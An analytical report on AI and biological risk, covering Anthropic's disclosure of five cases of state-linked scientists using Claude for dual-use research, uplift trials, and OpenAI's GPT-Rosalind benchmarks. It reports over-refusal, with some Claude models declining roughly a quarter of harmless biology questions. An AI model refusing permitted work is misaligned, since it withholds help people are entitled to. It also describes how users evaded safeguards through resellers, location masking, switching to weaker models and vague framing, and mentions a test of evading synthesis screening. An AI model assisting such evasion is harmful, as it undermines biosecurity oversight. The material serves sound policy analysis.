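This is consistent with the decision to put Opus 4 under ASL-3, because the two statements are about different people. In 2025 Anthropic worried that amateurs might recreate known weapons. It now also worries about trained scientists, including those who work for governments. The change matters for judging OpenAI's programme because a state laboratory already has many of the skills and materials that a novice lacks.

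### The five cases of September 2026

Anthropic published the same document on 10 September 2026 to describe misuse it had disrupted over the previous eight months. Most of its 154 pages cover topics such as hacking, fraud and conventional weapons, but one part describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could help develop biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had ever published such evidence about its own platform.

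The people involved were working scientists and the resellers who gave some of them access. They used Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it, and they hid this. In at least four of the cases, the work was linked to a state or military institution. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries, institutions and specific agents, partly because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm.

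The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on a mosquito-borne virus. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that supplied AI models to dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with civilian or military ties. The platform's developer disguised users' locations and sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

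Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that hid the users' location, and informed government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The developer regained access within days. The research went ahead, and Claude helped edit some of the resulting documents. Anthropic was still banning related accounts when it published the report.

This case gives some support to OpenAI's claim that dangerous abilities will spread whatever OpenAI does, because scientists turned away by one company could use another company's model. Anthropic did not report how useful the other model was to the scientists, so it is unclear whether they got equivalent help.

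In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages on a project about how a bird influenza virus adapts to mammals. The researcher hid their location and identity, but appeared to belong to a credible institution. Claude helped to plan studies, analyse data and write up the work. Anthropic's classifiers blocked such research on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest. The company judged Claude's help to be limited and mainly clerical, and was more concerned about the research itself. The plan was at a very early stage, but the data suggested that the group probably had physical samples of the virus.

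The third case involved a reseller whose single account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used Opus 5, a much stronger model, to write a grant application for a state-associated laboratory that studies infectious diseases. Claude produced the whole application, from the central hypothesis to the contingency plans, in about an hour. The applicant wanted to find out how to weaken a virus in the family that includes smallpox. Because the aim was to weaken the virus, the application did not trigger the classifiers, but the same knowledge can also help someone keep a virus strong.

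The last two cases concerned toxins. One researcher built a catalogue of molecules from animal venoms, and then a system to improve on them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines. The catalogue could also have served as a starting point for harmful compounds, and the researcher cited articles about this problem. Another researcher redesigned toxins by computer for a national research programme, and wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude, telling it to keep the identities of some of the proteins vague. Anthropic's classifiers did little to stop either researcher, because Anthropic had built them to stop novices from making known weapons, and this was expert work on new molecules with medical uses.

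Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for using Claude from an unsupported region, a breach of its terms that it could prove. It could not prove that anyone was making a weapon, and did not claim to. It wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm".

The concealment doesn't by itself show bad intent, because a scientist in a country without access to Claude has to hide their location to use it, whether they are working on a vaccine or a weapon. The vague progress reports are more suspicious, although a researcher might also be protecting unpublished results or following an employer's secrecy rules.

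Anthropic argued that a scientist's intentions may not show whether the work is dangerous. It pointed to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them assumed that they were doing basic or defensive research because nobody had told them the programme's overall goal. The example is a good reason not to rely on what users say about their work, but it does not help much in deciding which projects to worry about, since researchers on legitimate projects would give the same answers.

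Anthropic also chose to present the most worrying cases. It separately searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of states it considers adversaries, and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic concluded that its evidence was "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". It thought the cases showed that state-linked scientists doing significant dual-use research routinely get around its restrictions. That more modest claim follows from the five cases if Anthropic described them accurately.

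### How others read the report

Anthropic had said only that the researchers' work *could* support the development of biological weapons, but some readers took it to mean more. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, researchers in these cases used the models "to develop biological weapons".

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, was alarmed for a different reason. "Right now, we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction," he said in a statement reported by Common Dreams. His objection does not depend on what the five scientists intended, since Anthropic might have had nothing to report if it had chosen not to look.

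Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, was more restrained. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he said that nobody had announced a plan to kill everyone "in a comic book kind of way" and called the situation "incredibly nuanced". The newspaper also reported that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate and had erred on the side of caution because missing malicious activity could have severe consequences.

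In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Jason Kaelber (2026), who uses AI in bioengineering and studies how viruses jump between species, takes a moderate view of the danger. He thinks AI tools already beat experts at certain design tasks and let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses. But he thinks the tools cannot invent a virus from nothing, and that their users still need supplies that only the biology industry provides. He sums up the cases as users asking for help "enhancing pathogens or toxins", which is harsher than Anthropic's account, where one project aimed to weaken a virus and another to find painkillers.

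Kaelber also argues that specialised design programs matter more than chatbots, so stronger chatbot safeguards probably would not prevent biological threats. If he is right, OpenAI and Anthropic are warning about only part of the problem, and perhaps the smaller part. Other biologists are even more dismissive, and Kaelber accuses them of encouraging complacency. He names Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, both AI experts with experience of designing synthetic viruses.

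### The charge of self-interest

A company that warns about its own product may also be advertising it, because warning that a model could help to make a weapon suggests that the model is powerful, and taking precautions makes the company look responsible. Kaelber notes that some people have taken warnings from AI insiders as "a hoax or marketing stunt". After the threat report came out, The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat it without asking meaningful questions.

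The essay *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, which predates the threat report, argues that Anthropic fears scenarios it has merely imagined and does not understand how biology progresses. The essay says policy should follow "actual empirical data and careful study". Anthropic has partly met this reasonable demand. It had run its own controlled trials by September 2025, and the five cases document what real people did. But what they did was research that might be dangerous, and the author could fairly answer that nobody has shown that it caused any harm.

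Barak replied to the sceptics that evaluations by OpenAI and its outside experts pointed to a real risk. He works for OpenAI, so he is hardly a neutral judge. Nikki Teran, who wrote about the agent for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, is better placed to answer them. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, she praised OpenAI for classifying the agent as High "even without definitive evidence of risk". On that view, developers should not wait for proof of danger before adding safeguards. This is a good defence of OpenAI's decision, but it leaves open whether the agent was dangerous.

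The companies' conduct is probably better evidence of their sincerity than their statements are. Blocking almost all biology questions on a new flagship model annoys paying customers, and a company that only wanted attention could have issued a warning without restricting the model. Anthropic also published several embarrassing facts, including that a banned developer returned within days and that its classifiers had failed to block most of the toxin research.

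These admissions lead to the conclusion that access should be limited to trusted users. Anthropic wrote that programmes for such users are "the only safe way" to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, and OpenAI was already selling GPT-Rosalind in this way. The conclusion may be correct, but both companies stand to gain if governments and customers accept it.

Outsiders can check some of the warnings. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before its release, including a version without biological safeguards, and kept control over its own methods, so it could contradict OpenAI's claims about what the model knows about biology. Anthropic's account of the five cases is much harder to check, because the company withheld details that would let another investigator identify the projects. It had good reasons to withhold them, but for now the public has to take its descriptions of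 the users and their work largely on trust.

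## What experiments show about AI help for attackers

Anthropic's five cases are good evidence that scientists use AI for risky research, but not of how much it helped them. Measuring that takes experiments, and the experiments so far have addressed three separate questions: whether a model can answer hard biology questions, whether it helps a beginner do laboratory work, and whether it helps an expert do something new. A model can know a lot of biology and still be of little use to a beginner, just as a surgeon may be unable to talk a stranger through an operation over the telephone.

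Researchers test an AI model's knowledge with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They use randomised trials to test how much a model helps beginners. These trials randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, so a large difference in results is probably due to the model. For experts, there are a few trials of written plans, but much of the evidence comes from specialists giving their opinions after trying a model.

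### What the models know

The most informative knowledge test is probably SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Ho and Berg describe it as a set of questions, often with images, about fixing problems in complex virology experiments, designed so that the answers can't be found online. Many depend on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually pick up by working beside someone experienced. According to the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, the model gets a laboratory scenario and must decide which factors to change. A baking version might provide a description and photograph of a collapsed loaf, along with the recipe, and ask the baker to tick every change that would help.

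*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave models questions with four to ten statements each and counted an answer as correct only if it picked out all the true ones. Expert virologists with internet access averaged just 22.1 percent on VCT questions from their own specialities.

That is less bad than it sounds, because strict marking can turn a moderate gap in judgement into a very large gap in scores. Suppose a question has five statements. An expert who judges each one correctly 75 percent of the time will get all five right only about 24 percent of the time (0.75^5). Someone who judges each one correctly 91 percent of the time will do so about 62 percent of the time.

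OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 percent on the VCT, according to SecureBio's report of December 2026. It did equally well on an updated version that is harder to answer by shortcuts, so its score probably didn't come just from clues in the wording. Both scores were roughly three points above those of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, had scored about 54 percent, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. GPT-6.2 Astra improved modestly on a test about working with human pathogens, but did worse than earlier models on tests of molecular biology and of very specialised knowledge.

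SecureBio corrects these scores for refusals by leaving out the questions a model declined to answer. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, refuses 40 and answers 36 of the other 60 correctly. Its uncorrected score is 36 percent and its corrected score is 60 percent. The corrected score is the better guide to the model's knowledge, and so to what someone could get from it with the safeguards off, but it is a poor guide to what an ordinary user would get.

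The correction also works badly when a model refuses many questions, because the ones it answers may be easier than the ones it refuses, which makes its score hard to compare with those of other models. In an earlier assessment, SecureBio noted that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35 and 90 percent of the questions on two other benchmarks, but scored higher than their rivals on the questions they answered.

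Even so, the question about knowledge is nearly settled. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 already outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own fields. With a model that far ahead, a few more points on the VCT are weak evidence of how dangerous it is.

### Beginners in a laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest test of whether this knowledge carries over to the laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks trying to learn molecular biology by themselves. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers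 switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use such models.

The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 sessions of four hours. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, so they had to find their own procedures and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and using cells to produce a harmless virus. Together these tasks stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The study also included a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid and an extra task in measuring RNA. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

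Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handling liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 55% | 69% |
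| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 7% | 10% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The evidence that AI helped was clearest for keeping cells alive, where people with AI succeeded about six days sooner. Among those who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 succeeded at this task with AI and 40 of 64 without it, a statistically significant difference. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into smaller steps, the AI group did better on all but one.

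Nine successes are very few to base a conclusion on. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have come out ahead. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

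Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Still, the most natural reading is that models from mid-2025 gave beginners only modest help.

The result surprised forecasters and experts. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome. The median prediction was that 12 percent of participants would finish the core tasks without AI and 27 percent with it. The virologists' median predictions were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 percent.

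Parry and colleagues also asked how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 or did a trillion dollars of damage. The median answer fell from 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent once the respondents knew the trial's result. When they imagined a future trial in which 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, the median was 0.7 percent. They therefore expected a fivefold gain in the laboratory to go with roughly double the risk. These are guesses, and they include accidents, but they are a rare attempt to use a laboratory result to estimate the change in the chance of an attack, which the trade-off between access and defence depends on.

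A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory had a more worrying result, but the evidence is weak. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. Even without any effect from AI, if the same four people would have succeeded either way, a random split would put at least three of them in the AI group about 26 percent of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. The pilot is perhaps more useful for the researchers' observations. For example, an earlier version of ChatGPT that they tried often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none.

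### Beginners at a computer

Beginners gained far more in the study by Zhang and colleagues, which was done entirely on computers. In it, 57 people without biology expertise worked on problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some worked with several AI models and others with only the internet. Accuracy was about 5 percent without AI and over 17 percent with it.

People with AI got 17 percent of answers right, compared with 5 percent for people without it. This is a large improvement, somewhat more than three times as many right answers. The paper's headline figure, that people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), is actually a ratio of odds, not of accuracy.

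On the VCT, beginners with AI scored 27.7 percent, beginners without it scored 5.1 percent, and experts averaged 22.2 percent. Beginners with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

But it is hard to tell how much of this the beginners did themselves. About 80 percent of those with AI used it to get direct answers to key questions, and the models often scored higher alone than beginners did with their help. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 percent unaided, while beginners with AI scored 25 percent. So Zhang and colleagues were partly measuring the models' knowledge again. The sample was also smaller than it looks, since only ten people did the six question-and-answer benchmarks, taking turns with and without AI.

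AI made no clear difference on one benchmark, a long virology design problem. Participants without AI scored 58 percent, and those with it scored 53 percent. The researchers suspect that AI gave no advantage because they had given everyone the scientific paper on which the problem was based. If they are right, much of the models' help elsewhere came from finding the right source. How much AI helps would then depend heavily on how hard the source is to find without it.

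*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from Amazon, also asked for written work but produced a more cautious result. People with a little college-level science wrote plans for simulated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group used a search engine, another used an AI model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

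Some of the AI-assisted plans contained instructions as good as an expert teacher's. But Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was both statistically significant and large enough to matter. They confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. In biology, they did not confirm that the model made plans materially better than what people could produce with public tools.

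### Why the results differ

Hands-on skill is one obvious explanation for the gap between laboratory and computer results. Somebody who has never handled living cells must learn what healthy ones look like and how to keep them free of contamination, and neither is easy to learn from text. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also suggests, based on the two studies, that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

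However, hands-on skill can't be the full explanation, because AI seemed to help most with keeping cells alive, which depends on that kind of skill. It did not help people finish the DNA assembly task, which depends more on choosing the right pieces. Hong and colleagues found that the models frequently recommended the wrong sequences and materials for that task.

In November 2026, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND jointly re-examined the participants' conversations with the models. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), found that the models often gave incorrect advice and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. In its summary, a model from mid-2025 recommends the wrong DNA fragments and method, and a 2026 model gets both right.

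If beginners in the trial failed only because they were clumsy, better models would not help them much, but if they failed partly because the models misled them, the help should grow as models improve. Models have improved a lot since the summer of 2025, so the trial probably understates what a beginner could do with the best models of December 2026, though nobody knows by how much. The forecasters in the survey by Parry and colleagues expected only slow change. After seeing the trial's result, they predicted that 7 percent of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030. They had overestimated AI before seeing the result, so they may have overcorrected.

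Many participants also used the models badly. Forty percent of the AI group in the laboratory never uploaded an image, even though a photograph is often the easiest way to show what went wrong. But participants who used AI more did not do noticeably better at keeping cells alive, so encouraging them to use it more may not have changed much. Beginners may also lack the background to spot a wrong answer or think of a good follow-up question.

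### Experts

Trained scientists have less trouble with both, because they know how to use a pipette and are more likely to notice when a model's suggestion makes no sense. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training may gain more than complete beginners, while specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. The people Anthropic caught using Claude for risky work were also experts. So evidence about experts matters at least as much as evidence about beginners, but there is much less of it.

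The most direct evidence comes from written exercises. In Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists planned how to carry out a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with an AI model earned about 64 percent of the available marks, and those with only the internet earned 37 percent. Even the best plans were not fully workable. The exercise involved 33 people and no laboratory work, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

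SecureBio's specialists tried GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards and reported "meaningful expert uplift on dual-use tasks", although the model still needed human judgement. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, because the testers were SecureBio's own employees and nobody worked unaided for comparison. The two pandemic scientists quoted by Turner found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at devising novel threats. These findings are compatible, because a model can save an expert a lot of work on an existing idea even if it is poor at producing new ones.

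Other tests measured what the models can do on a computer with little or no help. SecureBio asked agents to rebuild published AI tools for biology from the papers describing them. Astra, without safeguards, reached between 78 and 107 percent of the original tools' performance, so in some cases the rebuilt tool was better than the original. On a test of getting past synthesis screening software, the same model version scored 69.8 percent, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8 percent. SecureBio judged that the approach GPT-5.6 Sol had found on a similar test would be inconvenient for an attacker in practice. The versions with OpenAI's normal safeguards refused that task.

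AI also seems to help professional scientists less with laboratory work than with computer work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory. This is only indirect evidence about attackers, because those researchers were not trying to do anything dangerous.

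Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of experts. In an essay for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), an organiser of the Active Site trial explains that such trials are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success at novel research is difficult to define, and research with dual-use potential needs stricter oversight. A success rate may also be the wrong measure. An expert who would succeed half the time without AI can at most double that rate with it, but might finish in a month instead of a year, or attempt something much more ambitious.

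The shortage of evidence about experts affects both sides of OpenAI's argument. The defenders who get GPT-Rosalind are also experts, and a model that speeds up their laboratory work would probably speed up similar work by a hostile state's scientists if they had access to it.

### The dispute over what the tests measure

Sceptics think most of these tests are better measures of answering questions than of making weapons. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues make the fullest case in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). They point out that an attacker needs equipment, materials, laboratory skill and a way to release the weapon as well as information, and they cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and materials. Help with one stage may hardly change the chance of success if an attacker would still fail at another. They recommend studying the whole chain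 from intention to harm.

The studies in their review, from 2023 and 2024, tested models such as GPT-4 and found no statistically significant uplift from AI compared with the internet. Those results are now only of historical interest, but the argument about the chain doesn't depend on them and applies to tests of GPT-6.2 Astra as well as GPT-4.

Ho and Berg reviewed the tests that eight AI companies had reported by June 2025. They consider a low benchmark score reassuring, because a model that can't answer the questions probably can't help an attacker much, but they find a high score ambiguous. For instance, one set of questions tests whether a model can find errors that the test's designers inserted into published laboratory procedures, but a real attacker could just look up the correct version.

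They were also frustrated by how little the companies disclosed. Anthropic, for example, said that a fivefold improvement over people with only the internet would indicate significant additional risk, and gave the internet group's score as 25 percent. Five times that is 125 percent, and Anthropic did not explain whether such a score was possible. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed marking scheme could help an attacker, but disclosing the range of possible scores would pose little danger.

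Ho and Berg also replied to the sceptics that virologists do not seem to regard physical skill as a much greater obstacle than the others, and that quite a lot of people already have access to a laboratory. So they thought the tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that nobody could rule it out. On that basis they considered Anthropic's precautions for Claude Opus 4 largely justified.

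The Active Site trial was the kind of physical test that the sceptics had asked for, and its main result supported them, at least for the models of mid-2025. But it did not test every step of an attack. It was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the organisers simplified some of the tasks and supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. It was also harder in some ways, because participants had only eight weeks and could not study at home. A determined attacker might spend months learning to get the most out of a model, or use software that other people had built on top of it.

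Keeping AI away from the comparison group is also hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, warns that search engines now include AI answers and that participants may use commercial models after hours. Either would make AI look less helpful than it is. Active Site blocked AI tools on its devices and network, and only four of the 76 people assigned to work without AI reported using it occasionally. Excluding those four from the analysis did not change the conclusions. The standard also recommends that researchers state what their study was too small to show, which Hong and colleagues did.

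Better evidence about beginners would be fairly cheap to gather. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and its organiser wrote in an essay for METR that the main obstacle to running more was finding good staff. The organiser proposed a new trial about every six months to keep up with new models. More than a year after the trial ended, no one appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models.

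## What the model adds for defenders

Defenders could already use public models such as GPT-5.5, so Rosalind Biodefense helps a vetted team only to the extent that GPT-Rosalind improves on them. GPT-Rosalind might be better at biology, or it might answer questions that GPT-5.5 declines. If most of the benefit comes from fewer refusals, OpenAI could provide it by relaxing the safeguards on an ordinary model for vetted users instead of building a special one.

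### How much better it is at biology

In the June 2026 system card, OpenAI compared the two models on four tests of useful research work. The scores are for first attempts. The last column compares how many tokens each model used. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model writes and that customers pay for.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Tokens used by GPT-Rosalind-5.5 |
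| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicinal chemistry (MedChemBench) | Read chemical structures, predict a drug's potency and toxicity, and decide how to improve it | 27.5% | 25.1% | 7% fewer |
| Genomics (GeneBench) | Plan and run a long analysis of realistic genetic data, including checks and corrections | 21.6% | 20.4% | 31% fewer |
| Applied research (LifeSciBench) | Handle the kind of request a scientist might make to a knowledgeable colleague | 63.4% | 58.8% | 3% more |
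| Laboratory work (Labwork Bench) | Work out how a change to a real laboratory procedure affects the result | 63.2% | 55.8% | 5% fewer |

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did better on all four tests, but in chemistry and genomics it solved only one or two more problems per hundred. The card gives no margins of error, so gaps that small could be partly chance. The 7.4-point gain on Labwork Bench is harder to dismiss. OpenAI built that test from unpublished data, so neither model could have memorised the answers.

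On its product page, OpenAI advertises much bigger numbers, such as a 53.7 percent increase in "performance per token" on GeneBench. This matches the June results. The score rose by about 6 percent, from 20.4 to 21.6, while the average answer shrank from 24,270 tokens to 16,721:

(21.6 / 16,721) ÷ (20.4 / 24,270) ≈ 1.537.

Most of the advertised gain is lower cost. This helps a drug company that pays by the token. A sponsored biodefense developer gets the model free, so the main benefit would be doing more work with a fixed allowance.

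The most detailed results are for *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, which has 750 tasks written by 173 scientists with doctorates and industry experience. Each task has its own marking scheme, with 25 items on average. In one task, the model gets data on which genes are active in different parts of a slide of cervical cancer, and must find the tumour and recommend treatments. It earns marks for identifying the tumour regions and for acknowledging that one promising drug is not yet standard care for this cancer.

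OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind passes 36.1 percent of the tasks and GPT-5.5 passes 25.7 percent, where a pass means earning at least 70 percent of the marks. This gap is more than twice the gap in the system card, although both scores are much lower. The card's 63.4 percent matches neither GPT-Rosalind's pass rate nor its average mark of 57.6 percent, so OpenAI probably used different tasks or marking for the card.

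A pass mark can also make a small improvement look large. If a model earns 68 percent of the marks on each of ten tasks, it passes none of them. With three more points on each, it passes all ten.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the LifeSciBench results. GPT-5.5 marks the answers, although outside experts wrote the marking schemes, OpenAI's Joy Jiao told Buntz (2026) in *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks*. The ranking included models from Google and xAI but none from Anthropic. OpenAI also uses LifeSciBench to guide model development, so GPT-Rosalind may have improved more on this benchmark than on biology in general.

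GPT-Rosalind improved most over GPT-5.5 on tasks involving language and judgement. It passed 57.7 percent of tasks about connecting laboratory evidence with what might help patients, compared with 36.8 percent for GPT-5.5. It also scored about 15 points higher at handling uncertainty and at giving answers an expert could act on. When tasks came with files or links, its lead shrank from about 15 points to 6, and it passed only 28.1 percent of those tasks. It passed 24 percent of the tasks that asked for an exact sequence or structure, which is a problem for biodefense because much of the work requires reading sequences and structures exactly.

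### The tests OpenAI uses to judge risk

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 improved most over GPT-5.5 on TroubleshootingBench, a test that OpenAI counts as a measure of danger. Scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had personally used in the laboratory and made up three realistic mistakes for each, and the model had to work out what had gone wrong. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 53.3 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 44.1 percent, a difference of about fourteen questions out of 156.

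OpenAI treats a model's practical lab know-how as a risk because lacking it is one of the things that might stop an attacker. But a vaccine researcher whose cells keep dying needs the same know-how. Labwork Bench, which OpenAI lists as a measure of benefit, tests a very similar skill, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 gained more on it than on the other three benefit tests. Most likely, OpenAI's extra training improved a general ability to troubleshoot experiments, which counts as a benefit on one test and a risk on another.

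OpenAI did not train the model specifically on virology or on creating biological threats, but its score on the risk test still rose. This example of dual use shows that leaving dangerous subjects out of training is not enough to make a model that helps only defenders.

The model scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on two other risk tests, and slightly lower on three.

| Risk test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
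| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | 53.3% | 44.1% | 49.6% |
| Specialist knowledge relevant to biological risk | 81.1% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| Picking out the protein that really binds to a target | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Troubleshooting published procedures | 36.4% | 37.3% | 36.7% |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 51.2% | 53.7% | 55.3% |
| Designing DNA that binds to given proteins | 13.6% | 13.8% | 16.5% |

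OpenAI writes that only the virology score fell below GPT-5.5's, but its figures show three lower scores. Two of those gaps are trivial. The models differ by about one of the 108 questions on published procedures and by one of the 550 attempts at DNA design.

The virology result is more interesting because most pandemics that defenders worry about would come from viruses. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing as GPT-5.5, also beat GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on that test. A team that needed help with a virology experiment would probably have done at least as well with an existing OpenAI model, if that model agreed to answer.

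### How quickly public models catch up

OpenAI changed several of the tests for GPT-Rosalind-6. The October 2026 safety document for that version has sections on medicinal chemistry, genomics and applied research, but none on Labwork Bench. Four new risk tests replace the ones on protein binding and DNA design. One of them concerns AAV, a harmless virus that gene therapies use to carry DNA into cells, so here again a risk test also measures medical usefulness. The document predates GPT-6.2 Astra by eighteen days, so it could not include a comparison between the specialised model and the newest public one.

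Public models have improved considerably since June. In November, OpenAI released a public version of its chemistry test, which it announced in *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* The test has 99 questions drawn from 117 papers and patents. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol, from June, earned 58.2 percent of the available marks, GPT-6 Astra 83.3 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra 84.5 percent.

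These scores cannot be compared with GPT-Rosalind-5.5's 27.5 percent, because the November scores include credit for partly correct answers. But general models gained 26 points on the November scale in less than five months, while specialised training had added 2.4 points on the June test. Even allowing for the different scales, a vetted team that stayed on an old version of GPT-Rosalind would probably soon do better with a new public model, at least in chemistry. OpenAI acknowledged that the models might have already seen some of the published material, and that the results do not establish whether the models can discover drugs or improve laboratory decisions.

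Other tests support the same conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared three weeks after GPT-Rosalind-5.5, and SecureBio found that it beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of four biology benchmarks. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that proteins designed by GPT-6 models bound to five different targets. Two of the biodefense partners want GPT-Rosalind for similar work. OpenAI has also begun to test how well its general models interpret raw data from routine experiments. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 such tasks and reported improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

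If OpenAI keeps basing new versions of GPT-Rosalind on its latest general models, vetted users may keep a small lead in skill. This lead alone seems unlikely to justify a separate programme.

### What public models decline to answer

SecureBio built the BioTIER benchmark to measure whether models refuse the right biology questions. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) divides 542 prompts written by fifteen specialists into three tiers.

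| Tier | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe Avoidance: a narrow set of the most dangerous topics | 249 | Nobody among general users; perhaps biosecurity specialists after extra vetting |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern: research with notable potential for misuse | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology: harmless questions, including general ones about risky subjects | 144 | Everyone |

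The middle tier matters most for trusted access. It includes detailed questions about measuring how much of a pathogen a sample contains. A scientist testing an antiviral drug has to measure this to find out whether the drug works. Under the scheme Marshall and colleagues propose, an ordinary ChatGPT user would get a refusal, while a verified scientist would get an answer.

Marshall and colleagues gave each prompt to each of 52 models ten times. Three other AI models judged by majority vote whether each answer contained what the user asked for. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98 percent of the harmless questions. The main exceptions were Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7 percent. The harmless questions these two refused were mostly about subjects close to dangerous ones.

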